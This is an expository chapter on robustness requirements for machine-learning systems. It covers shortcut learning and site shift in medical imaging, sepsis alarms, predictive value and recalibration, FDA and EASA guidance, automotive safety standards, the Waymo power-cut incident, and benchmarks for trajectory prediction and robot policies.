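| Prevalence | Doctors test healthy people as well as people with symptoms. | A larger share of the alarms is false. |
| Clinical practice | Doctors take the X-ray before treatment instead of after it. | Traces of the treatment, which the model relied on, are missing. |

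*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the last row. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many training images of collapsed lungs show the tube. A model that learned to recognise tubes could score well at every hospital that uses them. In an emergency department, it would miss the patients who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

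Medical researchers also use "robustness" for problems other than a new site. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, sorted 274 publications into eight concepts: altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels, rare classes, the choice of features, the choice and training of the model, new populations or settings, and deliberate attacks. Altered inputs were the most common, at 27% of the 526 applications they counted. About a fifth of the applications that used clinical records dealt with missing data, and only deep-learning applications dealt with attacks. The list can help find gaps in a requirement. For example, a model that uses blood tests needs a limit on how much worse it may get when one result is missing, which a requirement copied from an imaging project would leave out.

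### Why a small average loss can be unacceptable

When a disease is rare, a model's failure in one group of patients is especially hard to see in an average. Suppose a programme screens 200,000 women for breast cancer, 1,000 of whom have it, and a model finds 90% of the cancers. One clinic, which examines a tenth of the women, then buys a new scanner, and sensitivity there falls to 70%. The model now misses 20 more cancers, but sensitivity across the programme falls by only 2 points, to 88%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 points, because it is calculated over all 200,000 women.

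A tolerance of 1 percentage point in accuracy would therefore allow the model to miss every cancer at that clinic, and even every cancer in the programme. The requirement should set a minimum sensitivity for each scanner and patient group.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Four studies from 2018 to 2021 shaped how researchers test medical models. The models in those studies are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current products perform, but newer models can still fail for the same reasons.

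Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both. The table shows each model's AUC (also called AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

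| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, far above its score at either hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In nearly three quarters of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient from the pooled images, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861.

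A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that staff place beside the patient to show left and right, but most other parts of the image also revealed which hospital it came from.

To test whether models use this clue, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The rise in the pooled AUC is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a clue. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

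Pooling data from different hospitals is still sensible, because the model trained on both had the highest score in Indiana. A team can avoid mistakenly expecting an AUC of 0.931 at a new hospital by reporting the AUC for each hospital separately.

Training for a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could distinguish without error between portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards and those taken in its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in machines only when they looked through the images themselves.

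### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that their models could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken the positive and negative images from different sources, so any feature that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their second combined 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from one region of Spain.

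The model trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. Performance also dropped sharply when a model was trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset, so taking all training images from one region did not prevent the problem. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out two other explanations by showing that the gap remained with simpler models and when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

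They also looked for the shortcuts directly by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image and comparing the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Putting the positive image's marker in the negative image multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

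A test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that exists there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both places, a model could use sex as a clue and still pass the external test. A team should therefore combine external tests with edits like the marker swap, which change the suspected clue but not the disease.

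### Failures in clinics and hospital wards

The model for diabetic eye disease that had trouble in Thailand shows a different weakness. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used it at 11 clinics. The system did not grade blurred or dark photographs, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room they could darken, which made it harder to photograph the back of the eye clearly.

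Rejecting a bad photograph is a reasonable fallback, since a wrong grade could leave a patient untreated. But nurses had to refer patients whose photographs were rejected to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Requirements for such a system should limit the share of rejected images as well as the errors on accepted ones. They should also cover clinic lighting, which the provider may be able to improve more easily than the model.

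*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated a model that hundreds of US hospitals had already installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, the electronic health records supplier Epic, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. On 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, the AUC was 0.63. At the alarm threshold the study examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and about one in eight of those alarms was correct.

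Hospitals define and record sepsis differently, which may account for part of the gap between the two AUC figures. A hospital therefore has reason to test a model against its own definition of sepsis before staff rely on the alarms.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Even a model with stable sensitivity and specificity can become much less useful when a disease is rarer. If p is the prevalence, the positive predictive value is

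PPV = sensitivity · p / [sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)].

Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and apply it to 1,000 patients in each of two places.

| | Emergency department | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 2% |
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |
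| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |

The model is unchanged, and its accuracy is 90% in both places. Its sensitivity and specificity also stay the same, but its positive predictive value falls by 54 points, so the measured drop depends on which metric the requirement uses. In the screening programme, more than five in six alarms are false, and staff may begin to ignore them. Restoring the positive predictive value to 69% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.2%.

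A model's positive predictive value can also be higher at a hospital where the model performs worse. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of their NIH-trained model at each hospital so that it found 95% of the pneumonia cases. The model separated sick from healthy patients less well at Mount Sinai than at NIH, but its positive predictive value was 40.1% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at NIH, because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai. A buyer who compares results from two hospitals therefore needs to know how common the disease is at each.

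#### Local recalibration

If only the prevalence has changed, which is a label shift, a hospital can correct the model's probabilities with a formula. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For an old prevalence p and a new prevalence p′,

new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)].

Suppose the developers calibrated the model at a prevalence of 20%, and it gives a patient a 50% probability of disease, which is odds of 1. At a prevalence of 2%, the odds are 0.082 and the probability is 7.5%. A doctor who would order a scan at 50% might well decide against it at 7.5%.

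When the disease also looks different at the new hospital, this formula is not enough. The hospital can then fit a correction to its own labelled cases:

log-odds after correction = a + b · (log-odds from the model).

The correction requires estimating only two numbers, a and b, so a few hundred cases may be enough if a fair number of them have the disease. The correction can matter a great deal. The slope of a plot of actual against predicted risk should be 1, but Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047 to 10.4 when they moved models between hospitals.

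Like temperature scaling, this correction keeps the patients in the same order (as long as b is positive), so it cannot help a model that relies on the wrong signs.

### Validation at new sites and in later periods

In medical research, external validation means testing a model on held-out hospitals, and local validation means testing it at the hospital that plans to use it. For a long time, few studies did either. A 2019 review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, cited in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025), found external validation in fewer than 6% of them.

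A developer who wants to sell a system widely should test it at several external hospitals. The number of patients with the disease matters more than the number of images. Zech and colleagues had 3,807 images from Indiana but only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for their best model's AUC ran from 0.745, which would be no better than an ordinary result at NIH, to 0.885, which would be excellent.

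Performance can also differ between datasets from one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, with 9,860 patients up to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, with 5,893 patients up to January 2022. Changes in the virus, vaccination or treatment could have contributed to the drop, but the two periods overlap by almost a year, so time is not the only possible cause. A lucky split of the first set could also explain it, and Shenouda and colleagues examined this by dividing that set's training data in 200 new ways. A developer can do the same before attributing a drop to a new period. The most useful test set for a hospital is recent, because it reflects the patients and routines the model will be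 used with next.

A team should report results separately by scanner, department, age, sex and ethnic group, with the number of sick patients in each group. The programme with the new scanner had only 100 cancers at the affected clinic. Finding 70 of them gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 61% to 79%, which is wide but still clearly below 90%. With ten cancers, the team would learn very little about sensitivity from the same test. It should then report that the evidence is insufficient instead of merging the small group with a larger one.

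#### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live patient data but does not show the output to doctors. Staff later compare the output with the final diagnoses. The trial tests how the model handles problems that a stored dataset leaves out, such as late laboratory results, missing fields and image files in an unexpected format. It also shows how many alarms a day the staff would receive.

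How long a hospital needs to test a model depends on the prevalence of the disease. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 patients with the disease. A department that examines 100 patients a day would need a week at a prevalence of 20% and ten weeks at 2%. The hospital also has to follow up patients the model did not flag, to find the cases it missed.

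A silent trial at the Thai clinics would have revealed that photographs were being rejected, but not what nurses and patients did after a rejection. A hospital should therefore follow a successful silent trial with a period of supervised use in a few departments.

### Training methods for medical images

Augmentation can prepare a medical model for the scanners and stains a team expects, but not for an unfamiliar mix of patients.

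Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried to protect medical models from changes in contrast and deliberate attacks at the same time. Their method, RTDA, combines AugMix with adversarial training. Its loss is

L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · JS(f(x); f(a(x)); f(x + δ)),

where x is the original image, a(x) an augmented copy and x + δ an adversarial copy. The first part teaches the model to classify the adversarial copy correctly. The second is AugMix's consistency loss, with the adversarial copy in place of one of the two augmented copies.

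One study compared RTDA with six other training methods on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from 195 ultrasound videos. It measured the effect of contrast with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

| Images | Under attack | Under changed contrast | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points better under strong attacks. | Simple contrast augmentation and AugMix were better. | No loss |
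| Mammograms | RTDA was best except under the strongest attacks. | Only simple contrast augmentation was better. | No loss |
| Ultrasound | RTDA stayed above 70%, but plain adversarial training was at least as good. | AugMix and an earlier combined method were better. | A small loss |

RTDA is thus a compromise for a system that faces both threats. A hospital that worries mainly about a new scanner would do better with contrast augmentation, which is also much faster to train. The evidence on distribution shift is limited because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues created the shift by changing the contrast of existing images and used the same kind of change in training. They did not test the models at a second hospital, and they leave clinical validation to future work.

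### US rules on model changes

A manufacturer that wants to retrain a medical model, or adapt it to a new scanner, may need new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the manufacturer can describe the changes in advance, it can list them in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

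The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

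The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance sets out the validation methods in detail. Its main recommendations on robustness are:

- Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.
- The manufacturer should set acceptance criteria in advance, and should record a failed change and not introduce it.
- Tests should compare the new model with both the original and the latest version.
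- The plan should address high-risk patient groups and differences in how sites acquire their data.
- The manufacturer should describe how it will monitor the device in use, and whether it can return to an earlier version.

Comparing each update with the original version prevents sensitivity from declining gradually. If each update were compared only with the one before and could be 1 point less sensitive, five updates could all pass and still lower sensitivity by 5 points in total.

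One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to raise sensitivity, and to add new X-ray machines if performance on them is statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones. Neither change requires a new application. Detecting collapsed lungs as well would require one, because the plan does not mention them. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software for ventilator settings as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method that determines the right answer). This also requires a new application, because the manufacturer did not follow its own protocol.

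A plan can allow different versions at different hospitals, which makes local retraining possible. The manufacturer must then track which version each hospital uses, or it cannot tell whether a drop in performance comes from the patients or the update. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law.

#### Monitoring a device that has not changed

The FDA's guidance on monitoring devices between updates is less settled. Its broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, dates from January 2025 and is marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority of the two lists in its guidance agenda. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that the head of the FDA's device centre still plans to issue it and wants manufacturers to validate models in the population that will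 use them.

The FDA has also asked the public which metrics, data sources and monitoring methods work in clinical use, as the law firm Fenwick describes in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), treats monitoring and the evaluation of real-world performance as separate steps in a device's life.

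Hospitals should set robustness requirements in their purchase contracts rather than wait for a standard metric. A contract can state the minimum sensitivity for each important patient group, the maximum number of false alarms per day, and how often the hospital will check both against confirmed diagnoses. It should also require the manufacturer to announce every update early enough for the hospital to repeat its local test.

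## Robustness requirements for vehicles, aircraft and robots

The output of a model that steers a car takes effect within a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to check it first, as a doctor can with a diagnostic model. It also changes what the car's sensors record next. Requirements for moving machines therefore have to cover whole sequences of outputs, rare combinations of conditions, and a fallback that works while the machine is in motion.

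### Sequences, rare combinations and stopping

A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.85 m on each side. If its heading is wrong by half a degree, it drifts 0.87 m sideways over the next 100 m, enough to cross the lane line. Normally the driving model corrects the drift after a few frames. But recordings of careful drivers contain few images from the edge of a lane, so a model trained on them may be least accurate when the car has drifted there and needs to be steered back.

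A machine's ability to recover from mistakes matters as much as how often it makes them. Suppose a robot needs 400 steps for a task and has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step. If every mistake ruins the task, the robot succeeds with probability 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%. If it recovers from nine mistakes in ten, it succeeds 96% of the time. Testers should therefore also measure recovery by starting the machine in a bad position, such as a car halfway out of its lane.

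Accuracy on single frames also doesn't show how errors cluster. A detector that finds pedestrians 95% of the time may miss each pedestrian in an occasional frame, which is harmless, or it may miss the same one pedestrian in 20 in every frame, perhaps because of a dark coat. A requirement should therefore limit how long the detector may miss the same person.

Rare combinations of conditions matter because a fleet drives far more hours than any test. Suppose low sun affects 5% of driving time, wet roads 10% and worn lane markings 8%. If these are independent, all three coincide 0.04% of the time. A 10,000-hour test would include about 4 hours of this combination, while a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would encounter about 4 hours of it every day.

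Stopping is often a good fallback for a vehicle on a quiet road, but not on a railway crossing or in a fast lane. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying safely, which requires a source of information that has not also failed. For example, if a landing aid fails at 60 m while the aircraft is descending at 3.5 m per second, the crew has about 17 seconds before touchdown to climb away or continue with other instruments.

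### Road vehicles: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, published as a full international standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. For example, a camera with no defect may fail to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver sleeping while a driver-assistance system steers.

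In outline, a team following ISO 21448 works like this:

1. Specify the function and its operating domain.
2. Identify the hazards and set criteria for acceptable risk.
3. Look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
4. Change the design or restrict the operating domain.
5. Test the known hazardous scenarios.
6. Search for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied traffic or simulating random combinations.
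7. Judge the remaining risk, and keep monitoring after release.

Restricting the conditions in which a system operates is often the quickest remedy for a lack of robustness. For example, a shuttle that cannot reliably detect pedestrians in heavy rain can stay in the depot when it rains. Since rain may also start during a journey, the shuttle must be able to detect it, which is easier than detecting pedestrians in heavy rain, and have enough time to reach a safe place.

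Searching for unknown hazards is the hardest step to finish. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous misjudgements occur less than once per 100,000 hours, a team needs about 300,000 hours of representative driving without one. A substantial software change can make those hours less relevant. Teams therefore combine road tests with simulation and deliberate searches for conditions that trigger misjudgements.

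ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must convert into a standard or withdraw within six years. It adds a way to derive the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, and it treats datasets as products with their own requirements, checks and maintenance. It also covers safety analysis of AI errors, protective measures in the system's design, monitoring in use and the argument that the system is safe enough.

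For example, a vehicle-level requirement to avoid pedestrians might become a requirement to detect them at 40 m within 0.3 seconds. The dataset must then contain enough examples of pedestrians at that distance, including people in dark clothes at night. ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply these numbers, so the manufacturer must derive them from the vehicle's speed and braking distance.

#### Driverless taxis in a power cut

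On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Reuters reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets and that the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests caused a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

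Waymo's cars could handle one dark traffic light, so they would probably have passed a test at a single junction. Designing the fallback to remote staff should have exposed the problem, because the design has to cover how many requests staff can handle when one cause affects the whole fleet. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dark junction every five minutes and ask for help one time in ten. Remote staff then receive ten requests a minute, and if each takes a minute to answer, fewer than ten people cannot keep up. Simulating a power cut across a whole district would have tested this beforehand. Waymo later announced a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts.

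### Aircraft: EASA's guidance on stability and robustness

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no binding technical rules for machine learning yet. Its most detailed final text is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. EASA says in the foreword that the paper's objectives can be used but are not definitive or detailed guidance. It may still refer to them in an individual certification project, so a manufacturer cannot safely ignore them.

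Issue 02 uses "stability" to mean resistance to small fluctuations and "robustness" to mean performance in adverse conditions. Both are forms of robustness in the general sense.

| Objective | What the applicant examines | Changes to consider |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced or wrongly labelled training data, random starting parameters, different settings |
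| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Input fluctuations such as sensor noise, across the whole operating domain |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Snow, fog and other extreme cases, out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial cases |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Stability and robustness of the version that runs on the aircraft | Sensor noise again, and extreme and out-of-distribution cases |

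Small changes in the training data may produce very different models. LM-11 addresses this problem, which testing one finished model cannot reveal. IMP-09 and IMP-10 call for repeating the checks after developers convert the model for aircraft hardware. EASA considers formal verification promising for LM-13 but notes that current methods seem limited to local evaluations.

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA expects the machine-learning component to have its own operating domain description, which guides how developers select, collect and prepare its data.

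Issue 02 also asks for performance results that cover all pairs of domain parameters. This keeps testing manageable. Ten parameters with four values each have 1,048,576 combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen test cases can include every pair of values. These cases can still miss a dangerous combination of three values, such as low sun, a wet runway and worn markings, so a team should add the combinations that its safety analysis identifies.

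Two newer EASA texts are proposals. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a second notice, planned for 2026, that would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, for consultation until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still described both texts as proposals in a paper for a conference that September.

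### Predicting where other road users will go

A self-driving car has to predict the paths of the vehicles and pedestrians around it. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, tested how well such predictions hold up in unusual scenes. They took about 45,000 recorded scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and divided them in four ways, always with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. One division was random. The other three reserved a particular kind of scene for the test:

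- scenes with the most road users that do not affect the car, with those road users then removed
- scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance to the car
- scenes with unusual road layouts, mostly long, straight roads with few crossings

Each model predicts six possible paths. The final error is the distance between the real end point and the closest predicted end point. The collision rate is the share of scenarios in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's real path. The table shows two of the four models, with validation results on familiar scenes followed by test results.

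| Test scenes | AutoBot, final error (m) | Wayformer, final error (m) | AutoBot, collision rate (%) | Wayformer, collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.52 → 2.50 | 2.31 → 2.33 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 6.0 → 6.1 |
| Irrelevant road users removed | 2.63 → 3.34 | 2.43 → 2.94 | 2.3 → 2.6 | 6.7 → 4.2 |
| High safety relevance | 2.76 → 3.35 | 2.11 → 2.36 | 2.2 → 3.2 | 5.2 → 6.6 |
| Unusual road layouts | 2.53 → 3.46 | 2.72 → 2.93 | 1.8 → 1.7 | 5.3 → 5.3 |

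In the safety-relevant scenes, the final error rose by 13% on average across the four models, the smallest increase of the three shifts, while the collision rate rose by 30%, the largest. A requirement that limited only the distance error would therefore have missed most of the danger. Wayformer's lower collision rate in the second row is probably not an improvement, because removing road users leaves fewer to collide with.

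Navarro and colleagues also calculate two robustness scores. For each error measure, they divide a reference's error by the model's error and combine the familiar and held-out scenes:

score = average over the measures of √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on held-out scenes).

The quality score compares each model with a simple predictor that uses only the car's own past movement, and the stability score compares it with the same model under the random division. The simple predictor is the most stable, averaging 1.03 over the three shifts, but its predictions are poor. AutoBot is the least stable, at 0.84, yet it has the lowest collision rate in all three sets of held-out scenes, so stability alone is not a sufficient basis for a buyer's choice.

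Navarro and colleagues go too far in attributing all the differences to the shift. They trained each model once per division, and results can vary between training runs, as they did for the tumour model in WILDS. Safety-relevant scenes may also be harder to predict even for a model trained on them.

### New sensor positions and new platforms

The RoboSense 2025 challenge invited teams to build perception and navigation systems that work under changed conditions. It attracted 143 teams from 85 institutions (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *The RoboSense Challenge*). Its five tracks involved answering questions about driving scenes from degraded camera images, navigating among people, handling new lidar positions, finding aerial images from text descriptions, and adapting an object detector from cars to other platforms.

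In the lidar track, detectors had to work with sensor positions they had not been trained on. The best entry reached a mean average precision (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.784, compared with 0.605 for the organisers' baseline. This is good evidence that better methods help when a manufacturer moves a sensor. The performance drop caused by the move cannot be calculated from the results table, which has no scores at the original positions.

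In the cross-platform track, teams had labelled lidar data from cars and had to detect objects in data from drones and four-legged robots, for which they had no labels. The winner's average precision for cars was 64.2% when a detected box had to overlap the real one by at least 50%, but 25.4% when it had to overlap by 70%. The looser threshold may be enough for a robot that only has to avoid a parked car, but a robot that has to pass close beside the car needs the stricter one. The size of the winner's improvement over the baseline is uncertain because the organisers give two figures for the baseline's performance on cars, 52.7% and 28.5%.

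The navigation track shows how a combined score can hide a safety problem. Simulated robots had to reach a goal in buildings with up to six moving people. The winning entry reached the goal in 66.0% of runs and collided with a person in 32.4%. The baseline's figures were 54.0% and 39.2%. The ranking used

total = 0.4 × success rate + 0.3 × path efficiency + 0.3 × share of time at least 0.5 m from everyone.

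The score had no separate term for collisions, and an entry that collided less often, in 30.8% of runs, ranked below the winners. A robot can keep its distance 86% of the time and still hit someone in one run out of three. A robustness requirement needs a separate limit on collisions that good scores on other measures cannot offset.

### Changes before and during a robot's task

Conditions can also change while a robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates static shifts, which are set before the task begins, from runtime shifts, which occur during it. For example, a cup may be in an unfamiliar place from the start, or it may move while the robot reaches for it. The benchmark has 22 static and 20 runtime shifts and tests 17 robot policies (models that choose a robot's actions) on eight simulated tabletop tasks.

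Under normal conditions, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Static shifts, made before the task began, lowered success by 32.1 percentage points on average, and runtime shifts, made during the task, lowered it by 26.5. Neither kind of test can replace the other. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the place where it had to put an object changed before the task, but only 29.2% when it changed during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the change came before the task and 60.8% when it came during the task. A change during the task may do less harm if the robot has already completed the steps that depend most on the camera.

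Rewording the instructions made little difference to most policies, but this is weak evidence that they understand language. In other trials, policies moved almost exactly as before when the instruction was meaningless symbols, and still made the grasping movement when the object was gone. A policy that ignores its instructions passes every stability test, like the constant classifier, so the tester also has to change the instruction's meaning and check that the robot acts differently.

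*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tests three ways to recover from a runtime shift, with five policies.

| Response | Change in success rate, four policies (points) | Change in success rate, OpenVLA-OFT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | +18.9 to +28.1 | −15.7 |
| Replay the movements from an undisturbed run | −24.1 to −16.8 | −40.8 |
| Return to the position before the shift | −0.4 to +2.5 | −31.6 |

Pausing brought four of the five policies nearly back to their normal success rates but made the fifth worse, so a pause needs testing with the policy that will use it. Replaying old movements is a poor general response because the movements no longer fit the scene.

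Some combinations of shifts were much harder than the individual shifts. The π0.5 policy succeeded in 70.0% of attempts under one shift and 92.5% under another. If the failures were independent, it should have succeeded in about 65% of attempts under both shifts together, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. However, all five policies tested scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on this combination. Such similar scores may mean that the combination made most of the tasks impossible. A tester should confirm that a person controlling the robot can still do the task before attributing the failures to the policy.

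Further training on 80 demonstrations of the shifts, taken from other tasks, raised π0.5's average success rate under five families of shift from 47.9% to 70.1%. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the robot's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera.

### Five sources of shift in reinforcement learning

Many robot policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that earn a high total reward. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of this process into five parts. The world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The probability of the whole step is

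p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o given s) · p(a given s, o) · p(s′ given s, a) · p(r given s, a, s′).

Each factor can change separately. The table uses a warehouse robot as an example.

| Source of shift | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | p(s) at the start of a task | Staff stack the boxes in a new arrangement. |
| Observation | p(o given s) | Someone knocks the camera out of line. |
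| Implementation of the policy | p(a given s, o) | Rounding for a smaller chip changes some actions. |
| Dynamics | p(s′ given s, a) | On a wet floor, the same braking command stops the robot later. |
| Reward | p(r given s, a, s′) | The operator begins to penalise noise. |

A full description of a shift names its source and states whether it occurs between training and use, during use, or both. Obstacles that move under a fixed rule, such as one cell per step, are not a shift, because the observations change but the dynamics do not. If the obstacles start to move two cells per step, the dynamics have changed.

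A monitor that compares only observations will miss some shifts. Suppose a robot used to start on the left 70% of the time and now starts there 30% of the time, but a fault has also mirrored its camera image. In the images, the robot still appears to start on the left 70% of the time, so their distribution is unchanged. The fault would become detectable when the robot moved, because a left turn would look like a right turn. A team should also monitor whether actions have their expected effects.

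Robustness to one source does not show that a system is robust to the others, because a test of one leaves the rest unchanged. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate this with published results for a simulated robot hand. The table shows success rates in percent under the harder version of each change. The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them from published graphs.

| Method | Training conditions | New colours (starting conditions) | Moving background and light (dynamics) | New camera view (observation) |
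|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 | 22 |

PIE-G performs best of the three with new colours and worst with a new camera view. Severity can also affect the result, as PIE-G still succeeded 71% of the time under a milder change of camera view. A claim that PIE-G is "robust to visual changes" could therefore be true or false depending on the test. The claim should name the source of the shift, its range and whether it occurred before or during use.

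### Simulation and evidence from real machines

Simulation lets a team repeat dangerous or rare situations without risk to anyone. It also allows domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many versions of a simulator with randomly chosen settings. Training looks for the policy parameters θ that minimise

E[cost of the task with parameters θ in a simulator with settings ξ],

where the average runs over random settings ξ. Visual randomisation varies properties such as colour and lighting, while dynamics randomisation varies properties such as mass and friction. The idea resembles data augmentation, except that the policy's actions affect everything that follows.

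The range of training settings should come from the operating domain. A robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 0.34 m to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and 0.68 m at 0.3. If training includes only the higher coefficient, the robot may hit a shelf on a wet floor. If training includes friction far below that of any real floor, the robot may learn to brake too early everywhere, making it slower than necessary. A policy that can estimate friction from the robot's recent movements avoids some of this slowdown.

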